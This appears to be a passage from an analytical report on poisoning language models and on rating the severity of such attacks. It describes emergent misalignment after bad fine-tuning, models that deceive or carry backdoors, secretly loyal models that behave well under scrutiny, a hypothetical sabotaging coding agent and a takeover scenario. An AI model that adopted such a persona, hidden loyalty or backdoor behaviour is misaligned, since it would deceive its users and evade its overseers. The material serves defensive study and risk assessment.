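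Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

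An attacker would need a lot of bad data to produce this effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up three-quarters of the programming data. Nobody could get that much into a pretraining set by posting on the web. Wang and colleagues still describe poisoning as a practical risk, for example through a company's fine-tuning service, where a customer supplies all the data.

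### How often the models misbehave

Published rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this field needs stronger evidence, cites a rate of 4.01% for models trained on bad code. Most studies used a few dozen questions or fewer, often the original eight, and had another language model score the answers.

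Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and applied it to eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not score higher for giving more of it. They scored each model against its own behaviour before fine-tuning, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning that the model now misbehaves every time. A model that deceived in 60% of tests before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40.

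| Model | Average over all eight behaviours | Deception | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
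| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Size doesn't predict the scores. Ministral, with 14 billion parameters, changed almost twice as much as Llama, with 70 billion. But Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture, so its near-zero score isn't proof that it is safe. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run could give somewhat different scores.

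The last column matters most for severity. Help with weapons of mass destruction has by far the largest m of the eight behaviours, and it changed least in nearly every model. Deception changed more than any other behaviour in most models, including Gemma 4, where the low average alone would not have revealed it. The original eight questions can miss such changes completely. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test.

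Emergent misalignment also differs from losing refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. It then gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful questions hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues did find more dangerous answers in some models, with a score of 0.643 for Ministral, so this may depend on the model. A criminal therefore can't rely on this kind of training to produce a willing assistant. Ordinary users are the most likely to encounter the misbehaviour, and many would recognise advice to rob a bank as a fault and report it.

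Training a misaligned model on a few good examples can remove most of its misalignment, but developers shouldn't assume this will always work. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the model remained more likely to write insecure code. Rao and colleagues' model also recovered, after only 40 examples of sound financial advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They used a different model and subject, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one.

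### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model takes on a character. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. If fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, the model can learn to give it by becoming more like one of these speakers, who would also give bad advice about money and medicine.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models less misaligned. It was also more active in every misaligned model they examined. In a separate experiment, they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, and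 some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives another reason why training might favour such a general change. A model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but the general change is more stable and achieves the same result more efficiently. This finding is consistent with the persona explanation but does not depend on it.

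Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches character. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how closely each prompt resembled the training data. The closer the resemblance, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model instructed to act evil showed no such pattern.

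The form of the data mattered as well as its content. The same material caused about half as much misalignment in one format as in the other, and advice generally caused more than code. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the test questions look more like requests for advice. They also identified the internal change that insecure code had caused in one model and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, though it should have helped if both datasets had produced the same evil character.

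The two explanations may be more compatible than they sound. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A tendency to imitate bad characters could still be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. If Li and colleagues are right, an auditor who knows what the poisoned data looked like can predict which questions it will affect most, and so where to look.

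A more sceptical possibility is that any sufficiently odd data has this effect. *Position* reports that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological preferences, compared with 4.01% for bad code. But according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), benign versions of the harmful datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues measured changes close to zero for their benign datasets. So a misaligned answer after fine-tuning suggests that something in the data was unusual, but it isn't enough to show that someone supplied malicious data.

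### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, as when Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German. In the first experiment of this kind, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on those lists made it more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, could in principle let an attacker pass on a harmful trait through data that a human reviewer would find innocent.

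The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on without changing the model's own weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany each conversation. In one test, a model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instructions, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. The two models must also start from the same weights, as Cloud and colleagues had found.

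These conditions make the effect unlikely in pretraining, where developers train all the weights on text from millions of sources. The conditions are easier to meet when a company fine-tunes an open model on data that another copy of it wrote. Clean data can strengthen misalignment, just as it can strengthen a switch to German. When Clarke and colleagues added clean examples to a dataset that showed cheating on tasks, one model's misalignment rose from 6.7% to 15.7% in the situation that the cheating examples shared.

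### From political bias to secret loyalty

Unlike emergent misalignment, which makes a model worse without making it useful to anyone in particular, a secret loyalty would serve someone. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as a case in which somebody has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this. Secret loyalties can activate on anything from a single trigger to any situation the model classifies as relevant, and the model's response can range from one fixed action to whatever it predicts will help the actor.

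In *AI Integrity*, a report with recommendations for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank the ways an attacker could make a model serve their purposes. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying, because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. Basic backdoors come next, because they can stay hidden during tests. They are most worried about "sophisticated secret loyalties", which would lead a model to look for ways to help the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger.

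Their main reason is that a scheming model would be very hard to detect. Investigators can look for a backdoor's fixed response to a fixed trigger, but a loyal model could act differently each time and behave well whenever it expected scrutiny. It could also respond to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme in this way, but may gain them soon. In their view, the difference between a backdoor and a loyalty depends mostly on the model's abilities, and an attacker might use the same kind of poisoned data for both. An attack that produces only a crude bias in one model could therefore produce something much worse in a more capable one.

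The higher a kind of poisoning ranks, the weaker the evidence for it tends to be. Bowen and colleagues instilled political bias in commercial models with little difficulty, and Waight and colleagues linked real state media to models' answers. Backdoors work in many experiments. Banerjee and Aarne also give a real-world example, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training in 2025, and the text let users bypass the R1 model's safeguards. They rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, and they describe no comparison with a version of the model trained without the text. They give no example of a working, sophisticated secret loyalty.

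Their most detailed scenario also casts some doubt on the order. In it, a coding agent in 2028 adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before its developer finds out. Companies then have to rewrite years of work because they can't tell which code is safe. The agent does this without a plan of its own, using a backdoor triggered by signs that the software is American, because millions of programmers have already given it access to their code. A simple backdoor in a widely trusted agent could therefore do more harm than a sophisticated loyalty in a model with few permissions.

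### Could planted web pages create a loyal model?

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could instil a hidden loyalty by poisoning pretraining data. They describe such attacks as "spray and pray", because an outsider can't control whether the planted text survives filtering or affects the model as intended. A loyalty may require precise changes that are difficult to make so indirectly. Poisoning later stages of training would give an attacker more control, but usually requires access from inside the company. Their list of likely attackers therefore begins with governments and insiders, including senior executives, who might be able to override a company's security rules.

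*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that a loyalty should be harder for an attacker to teach a model than a backdoor. A backdoor requires the model to connect one cue with one response, while a loyalty has to hold in situations that the training examples never covered.

One reader of the post objected that models have already learned a great deal about the people they might serve. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler, without his name, inferred his identity and answered as he would, without being taught his aims. The post's author agreed that existing knowledge supplies much of what a hidden loyalty needs, but still thought a lasting goal harder to instil than a response to a trigger.

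The objection shows that an attacker may need to supply less information than one might think. But imitating Hitler in conversation is much easier than working secretly for someone over months of varied tasks. This experiment also used fine-tuning. Forethought lists the feasibility of such attacks as an open research question.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

Some researchers rank secret loyalties above every other form of poisoning because a loyal model might eventually control so much. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises the worst case, in which AI systems that secretly serve one person take over AI research, tamper with their successors' training to pass on the loyalty, and help that person seize power. After that, there might be nobody left who could retrain the models.

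An unlikely attack can have a higher expected toll than a more likely one if it would do enough damage. Suppose an attack on health advice has a 20% chance of success and would kill 100 people if it succeeded. Its expected toll is 20 deaths. A loyalty attack that would kill a million people has a higher expected toll if its chance of success exceeds 1 in 50,000.

No one can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack that precisely. For the loyalty attack to succeed, five things must happen: the data must get into training, the model must learn the loyalty, the loyalty must survive later training, the attack must go undiscovered, and someone must eventually give the model enough power. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000, and the health attack is worse. At 30% per step, the overall chance is about 1 in 400, and the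 loyalty attack is worse by a factor of more than 100.

An assessor who finds both estimates equally believable should use their arithmetic mean, about 1 in 800, rather than their geometric mean. The lower estimate is so small that the arithmetic mean is still about half the higher one. This is the best argument for taking the threat seriously before anyone has demonstrated it. A seizure of power might also be permanent, which is another reason to give the threat extra weight.

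But the same reasoning could put almost any imaginable disaster at the top of the list if it were bad enough. The result depends on the 30% figures being believable, and for most of the five steps no experiment supports them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which sets out research meant to prevent such an attack, is a self-described "rough research note", and its author expresses limited confidence in the conclusions. A very uncertain estimate can justify funding research into a threat, but it is a much weaker reason to tell a hospital to worry about secret loyalties before wrong doses.

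How much an attacker gains from a hidden loyalty also depends on what the model can do. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by giving Claude 4 Opus such a loyalty, because the model wasn't intelligent enough. That argument doesn't cover later models, and it is weaker now that models have improved greatly and people trust them with much more.

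### Easier ways to cause the same harm

A criminal who wants a model without safeguards has little reason to poison one that other people use. Bowen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data containing a small share of harmful examples removed the refusals of many open models, and anyone can do this to their own copy. The criminal would know within hours whether it had worked, whereas poisoning web pages would mean waiting months for a company to collect them and release a model.

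This lowers g, because an assessor should compare the poisoned model with the best alternative the attacker has. If a modified open model would raise the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%, and a poisoned commercial model would raise it to 3.5%, the poisoning adds only half a percentage point. It could add more if the commercial model were much more capable than any open one, but the attacker would still have to get past any other safeguards the company uses.

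Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals who want money off their list of likely attackers, reasoning that these criminals have better options, such as ransomware or data theft. Manipulating a model that gives investment advice might be profitable, but the attacker couldn't predict how traders would respond, and regulators look for unusual trades.

The objection that attackers have easier options is weaker for backdoors and secret loyalties. An attacker who changes their own copy of a model gains no control over the copy inside a bank or a defence ministry. To gain that control, they have to alter a model that the institution will choose to use, or attack the institution in some other way. Governments already have spies and hackers who can do the latter, often with more control over the result. Poisoning a widely used model could still appeal to governments because one success would reach thousands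 of institutions, including some they hadn't thought to target.

Institutions that use a model can limit what it could do even if they can't tell whether it is poisoned. A bank might let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve each one, which reduces the harm from a planted loyalty, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Banerjee and Aarne call such restrictions and monitoring "AI control" and include it among their four main defences, all of which they consider "significantly underdeveloped".

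## Rating the severity of an attack, with worked cases

A bank or hospital can't guard equally against every kind of poisoning, so it has to decide which attacks would be worst. Several organisations have published schemes for classifying or scoring attacks on software and AI systems. Most are meant for people defending a particular computer system, and none measures how many people would receive a poisoned answer.

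### What the published schemes measure

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. They define risk partly by how severe the outcome would be but provide no scale for severity, and they write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks. Their definitions class a planted false birthday and a planted false dosage as "integrity violations", because each makes a system produce the output the attacker wants. An engineer can use this classification to help choose a defence, but a hospital would need some other way to decide which falsehood to deal with first.

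OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning lists possible results, from biased answers to hidden commands, but doesn't score them. OWASP ranks poisoning as a whole against other risks to applications built on language models. Poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth in the 2026 list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for the rest. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

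OWASP (2026) uses incidents to test expert opinion, and the two rankings sometimes differed sharply. Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk. In prompt injection, someone's input makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend. It would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Some of those incidents could be undetected poisoning, because a person can report a false answer without knowing why the model gave it. Incident counts are therefore a weak guide to how common poisoning is. A single rank for all poisoning also hides differences in severity, such as the difference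 between a model giving a false birthday and giving a false dosage.

Security teams can score individual flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0 dates from November 2023, according to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. The score reflects the damage a flaw can do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of other systems it can reach. This meaning of "severity" is narrower than the one used to judge social harm. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the base score covers only the flaw's own characteristics, not the threat or the setting, and warns against using it alone to assess risk.

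CVSS users can also record predictable injuries and whether a system can recover, but these supplemental ratings don't change the final score, according to FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that users can separately account for injuries when they adjust a score to their own circumstances. A hospital could therefore mark a flaw as dangerous to patients, but it couldn't record how many patients the flaw endangers.

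CVSS may also barely distinguish one attack on a language model from another. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks with several systems and found that the scores varied very little relative to their average. They conclude that many of the factors in these systems suit such attacks badly, especially factors that allow only a fixed set of values. The scores could also have varied little because the 56 attacks were about equally serious, though that seems unlikely for so many.

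### A score for AI agents

OWASP has built on CVSS with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, which is designed for AI agents. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds points for what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, and memory that lasts between sessions. T is 0.5 if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 1 if attackers are already exploiting it. M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

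In one OWASP example, a flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. An unprotected agent with an F of 6.5 would produce the higher score: 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, because patching the flaw alone would barely lower the risk.

This approach suits a poisoned agent that can move a bank's money, but it works badly for health advice because the score ignores how many people use the system. Suppose two unprotected systems have flaws that score 5.0 under CVSS, and someone has shown how to exploit both. A chatbot with an F of 2.5 scores 6.2, which OWASP classes as Medium, even if it has ten million users. An office agent with an F of 8 scores 8.9, just below Critical, even if only one small firm uses it.

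The multiplier T can also lower the score too little, and M can lower it too much. T is the nearest equivalent to p, the chance that an attack works, but it never falls below 0.5 and reduces only the added points. The office agent would still score 7.0, or High, if the attack were purely theoretical. M is 0.67 when protections are strong, so no flaw can then score above 6.7, which is Medium, however many people it might kill if the protections failed. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

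OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It recommends treating scores within a band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical. Assessors can't add the scores either, which makes them unsuitable for measuring the total harm when an attacker plants thousands of small falsehoods. Estimates in dollars or deaths would suit that case better because they can be added.

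### Schemes that start from the harm

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, addresses social harm more directly. Its categories include financial, reputational, societal and user harm, so an analyst could file a wrong drug dosage planted in training data under user harm and a planted election rumour under societal harm. But the categories don't measure how much harm an attack causes.

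The OECD and the European Union define serious incidents by their results. The OECD counts an AI incident as serious if it leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the most capable models to report similar events. Both definitions cover harm to people who did not use the AI system.

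But a definition of this kind sets only a threshold, so one death and a thousand deaths both count as serious incidents. Applying it also requires someone to connect the harm with the AI system, which may never happen. The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, but no scale for comparing hazards by likelihood and size.

| Scheme | What it gives an assessor | Number of people exposed | Harm to third parties |
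|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Categories of attack | Not counted | Mentioned under misuse |
| OWASP's poisoning entry | A list of consequences | Not counted | Mentioned, without amounts |
| CVSS | A score from 0 to 10 | Not counted | Damage to other systems, with optional ratings for injury |
| AIVSS | A score from 0 to 10 | Not counted | Only through CVSS |
| MITRE ATLAS | Types of harm | Not counted | Covered, without amounts |
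| OECD and EU definitions | Whether an incident is serious | Not counted | Covered above a threshold |

### Using laboratory results without overrating them

The six laboratory measures that Fendley and colleagues catalogued don't count people or harm either, but each can inform part of an estimate.

| Measure | What it covers | Where an assessor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often the planted behaviour appears when it should | s, if the test questions resemble real ones |
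| Clean performance | How closely the poisoned model matches a clean one on other inputs | Time to discovery |
| Efficiency | How much data the attacker has to alter | p |
| Persistence | Whether the effect survives more training, a defence or a change of task | p |
| Clean label | Whether a person would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled | p, through the chance of passing human review |
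| Stealthiness | How well the poisoned data or the poisoned model escapes detection | p for the data, time to discovery for the model |

An assessor has to check how each paper defines its terms. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up a small share of the data. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training itself and hands over a finished model. A success rate from a model-poisoning experiment is almost no help in estimating what planted web pages could do. Vassilev and colleagues observe that papers in this field routinely rest on different assumptions and methods, so their results, including those on defences, can't be compared.

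He and colleagues tabulated how much access attackers are assumed to have in studies of every stage from pretraining to retrieval. Most studies let the attacker insert or alter some of the data. Others gave the attacker all of the data, and some gave full control of the model as well. He and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because outsiders seldom have so much access. Meta filtered the web text for its Llama models for safety and quality, developers supervise the writing of post-training data, and organisations such as hospitals can restrict who reaches the internal documents their AI systems look up. Fendley and colleagues point out that many studies also assume the attacker knows how the developer will train the model and can therefore rehearse the attack.

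The objection is a good reason not to use a laboratory success rate as p. Suppose a planted dosage takes hold in 80% of trials. If an outsider has a 10% chance of getting enough text through the crawler and filters, and the effect has a 60% chance of surviving post-training, then

p = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048

or about one-seventeenth of the laboratory figure.

The objection is weaker as a claim that poisoning is impractical. He and colleagues show that researchers have seldom justified the access they assume, which doesn't prove that attackers can't get it. They propose that researchers look for realistic routes, and Graf and colleagues have since measured one, through the comment sections of ordinary websites. The objection also barely applies to an insider or a company that gives away a model it has poisoned, and it doesn't change how much harm a successful attack would do.

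### Four cases

The formula for expected harm, H = p × Q × s × a × h, lets readers compare very different attacks. All the inputs below are invented, including the dollar values placed on injuries and lost opportunities.

| Attack | p | Q | s | a | h | Expected harm | Harm if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure date | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| A common dosage question | 0.05 | 5,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | $1,000 | $250,000 | $5 million |
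| A false accusation against a private person | 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| A disabled safeguard | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | $10,000,000 | $50,000 | $50 million |

The attack on the date has an even chance of working, because few documents give the true date. If it works, 1,000 people get the wrong date and ten of them act on it, perhaps by printing it in a programme that costs $10 to correct.

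The dosage attack probably fails, because so many accurate documents cover the subject. If it succeeded, it would change only one answer in 50, but that would still produce 100,000 wrong answers, and 5,000 people would act on them. Very different outcomes could produce the average harm of $1,000. If a death counts as $10 million, the average would be $1,000 if one in 10,000 people who followed the advice died and the rest were unharmed. It would also be $1,000 if everyone who followed the advice spent a day in bed and lost that much in pay.

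In the accusation case, a successful attack produces 100 false answers. Ten of the people who read them refuse the victim a job, a flat or a loan, and each refusal costs the victim $20,000. The audience is a tenth as large as in the obscure date case, but the expected harm is 2,000 times as large.

The attack to disable the safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If it works, 5,000 dangerous requests get a useful answer, and five of those answers lead to a crime that would otherwise have failed, at an average cost of $10 million. The expected harm is $50,000, but the actual harm is either zero or about $50 million.

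The dosage attack ranks first by expected harm, followed by the accusation, the safeguard and the date. The safeguard attack ranks first by harm if the attack succeeds, and the accusation drops to third. The first ranking suits a developer deciding which data to filter before training, while the second suits someone who has just confirmed that a model is poisoned, because the attack has already succeeded and p is 1. If a hospital finds both a false dosage and a missing safeguard in its chatbot, the fact that safeguard attacks usually fail is no reason to put the safeguard second.

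### Changing one input tenfold

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the total tenfold. Few assessors will know every input to within a factor of ten, so a ranking is worth little until someone has tested it.

| Attack | Original expected harm | One input ten times smaller | One input ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure date | $50 (fourth) | $5 (fourth) | $500 (fourth) |
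| A common dosage question | $250,000 (first) | $25,000 (third) | $2.5 million (first) |
| A false accusation | $100,000 (second) | $10,000 (third) | $1 million (first) |
| A disabled safeguard | $50,000 (third) | $5,000 (third) | $500,000 (first) |

The top three attacks are within a factor of five of one another, so a single tenfold error can put any of them first. Reporting only the original order would therefore overstate how certain the ranking is. For example, if the chance of disabling the safeguard is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, that attack's expected harm rises to $500,000, twice that of the dosage attack. If the poison alters one dosage answer in 500 instead of one in 50, the dosage attack falls behind the accusation and safeguard attacks.

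The date case ranks last in every version, so an assessor can safely set it aside. Its p and s are already 0.5, so each can at most double. Its audience, the share of people who act and the harm of each act would each have to be ten times larger before it matched even the safeguard case's $50,000.

Errors in the five inputs compound. Suppose each input could be up to three times too high or too low. If all the errors went the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of up to 3⁵, or 243. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be uncertain by a factor of about 12. A smaller difference, such as $250,000 versus $50,000, doesn't justify treating one attack as worse than another.

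The inputs can also depend on each other. An attacker who replaces a rare trigger with a common phrase raises Q, but also makes it more likely that a user will notice and complain. Raising Q tenfold without adjusting the other inputs would then overstate the gain.

### What the product leaves out

If the accusation succeeds, one person loses $200,000. The formula would give the same total if 200 people lost $1,000 each, which most of them could recover from. Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their wealth, which allows a rough comparison. If everyone starts with $250,000, the single large loss lowers welfare by ln(250/50), or about 1.61, while the 200 small losses lower it by a combined 200 × ln(250/249), or about 0.80. By this measure, the concentrated loss is about twice as bad. The gap would be wider if the victims had fewer savings.

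Timing can matter as much as the size of the audience. A false claim that a polling station has moved could stop people voting only until the polls close. The accusation might do most of its damage in the week when a school is checking the victim's references. If the assessor knows which date matters, Q should cover only the questions people ask before it, and h should fit that period.

Time to discovery affects Q more directly. Suppose the five million dosage questions arrive evenly over 500 days. If someone finds and corrects the false answer after 50 days, only 500,000 people will have asked, and the expected harm falls from $250,000 to $25,000. Finding the false answer may take much longer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to find flaws hidden in a model's weights, although they often can in open-source software. They also cite theoretical work by Shafi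 Goldwasser and colleagues on planted behaviour that no test could detect, though it remains unclear whether such attacks are practical.

Correcting the model doesn't undo harm it has already caused. OWASP's poisoning entry recommends keeping information supplied by users in a separate database so that developers can correct it without retraining, but this only makes the repair faster. An assessor could apply the three levels of the CVSS recovery rating to people: recovery without help, recovery that takes some action, and no recovery. The wrong date mostly belongs in the first level, a refused loan in the second and a death in the third. The assessor may already have counted permanence in h, for example by including a lifetime of lost earnings. In that case, the assessor should record it in a note beside the total without raising the total again.

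Lost trust can do more harm than the false answers. Suppose the dosage attack succeeds, newspapers report it, and a million people read that chatbots give dangerous medical advice. If 1% of them ignore sound advice as a result, at an average cost of $1,000, the total is $10 million, twice the direct harm of the attack. These numbers are invented too, and the publicity could instead reduce harm. Some readers may start to check doses with a pharmacist, which would protect them from ordinary model errors as well. An assessor should therefore count only lost trust in sound advice.

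### A procedure for assessors

1. Ask the model the affected questions with web search switched off and on. If the falsehood comes only from retrieval, deal with the web page or document, because retraining won't help.
2. Write down exactly which questions the attack affects, including any trigger, and estimate how many people will ask them while the model is in use. This is Q.
3. Test realistic questions and tasks to estimate s, and subtract the errors that a clean model makes.
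4. Estimate a and h with someone who knows the field, such as a pharmacist or a lawyer. Allow for checks that would stop the harm and for what the attacker could have done without the model.
5. Multiply Q, s, a and h to get the harm if the attack succeeds.
6. Estimate p by considering separately whether the text gets into the training data, whether the model learns from it, and whether the effect survives later training. If tests have confirmed the poisoning, set p to 1.
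7. Repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for each input, and note which ones change the ranking. Those are the ones worth measuring next.
8. Report the expected harm and the harm if the attack succeeds, each as a range. Add who would bear the loss, when it would fall, how long discovery might take, whether anyone could reverse it and how it might affect trust.

If the ranges for two attacks overlap heavily, raters should use the notes from the last step to decide between them. The accusation and the disabled safeguard, for example, have similar expected harm. A developer might deal with the disabled safeguard first because people could die, while a school that uses the same model to check job applicants has more reason to worry about the accusation.

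### Signs that a rating is wrong

A quick test of a severity rating is to imagine that a thousand times as many people use the model. If the poisoning needs no trigger, the rating should rise steeply. A rating that stays the same, as an AIVSS score would, doesn't measure social harm. For agents, the rating should also rise if a customer gives the model access to a bank account.

Some errors are visible in the inputs. A p of 0.9 for an attack by an outsider probably comes from a laboratory experiment in which the researchers planted the poison themselves. If the attack affects only one drug, a Q of several hundred million suggests that the assessor has counted everyone who asks about health. An estimate as precise as $253,400 is also a bad sign, because nobody could know all five inputs that well.

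An assessor can also compare the estimate with what has happened since the poisoned model's release. If the dosage attack succeeded, about ten people a day would act on a wrong dose for 500 days. If pharmacists and poison centres had noticed nothing unusual after six months, at least one input to the estimate would probably be too high. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence in the accusation case, because the victim may never learn why the applications failed.

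When two assessors' totals differ by more than a factor of ten, they should compare their inputs one at a time, because averaging the totals would hide the reason for the difference. Often they will agree on four inputs and disagree on the fifth, and collecting evidence on that one usually takes less work than arguing about the total.
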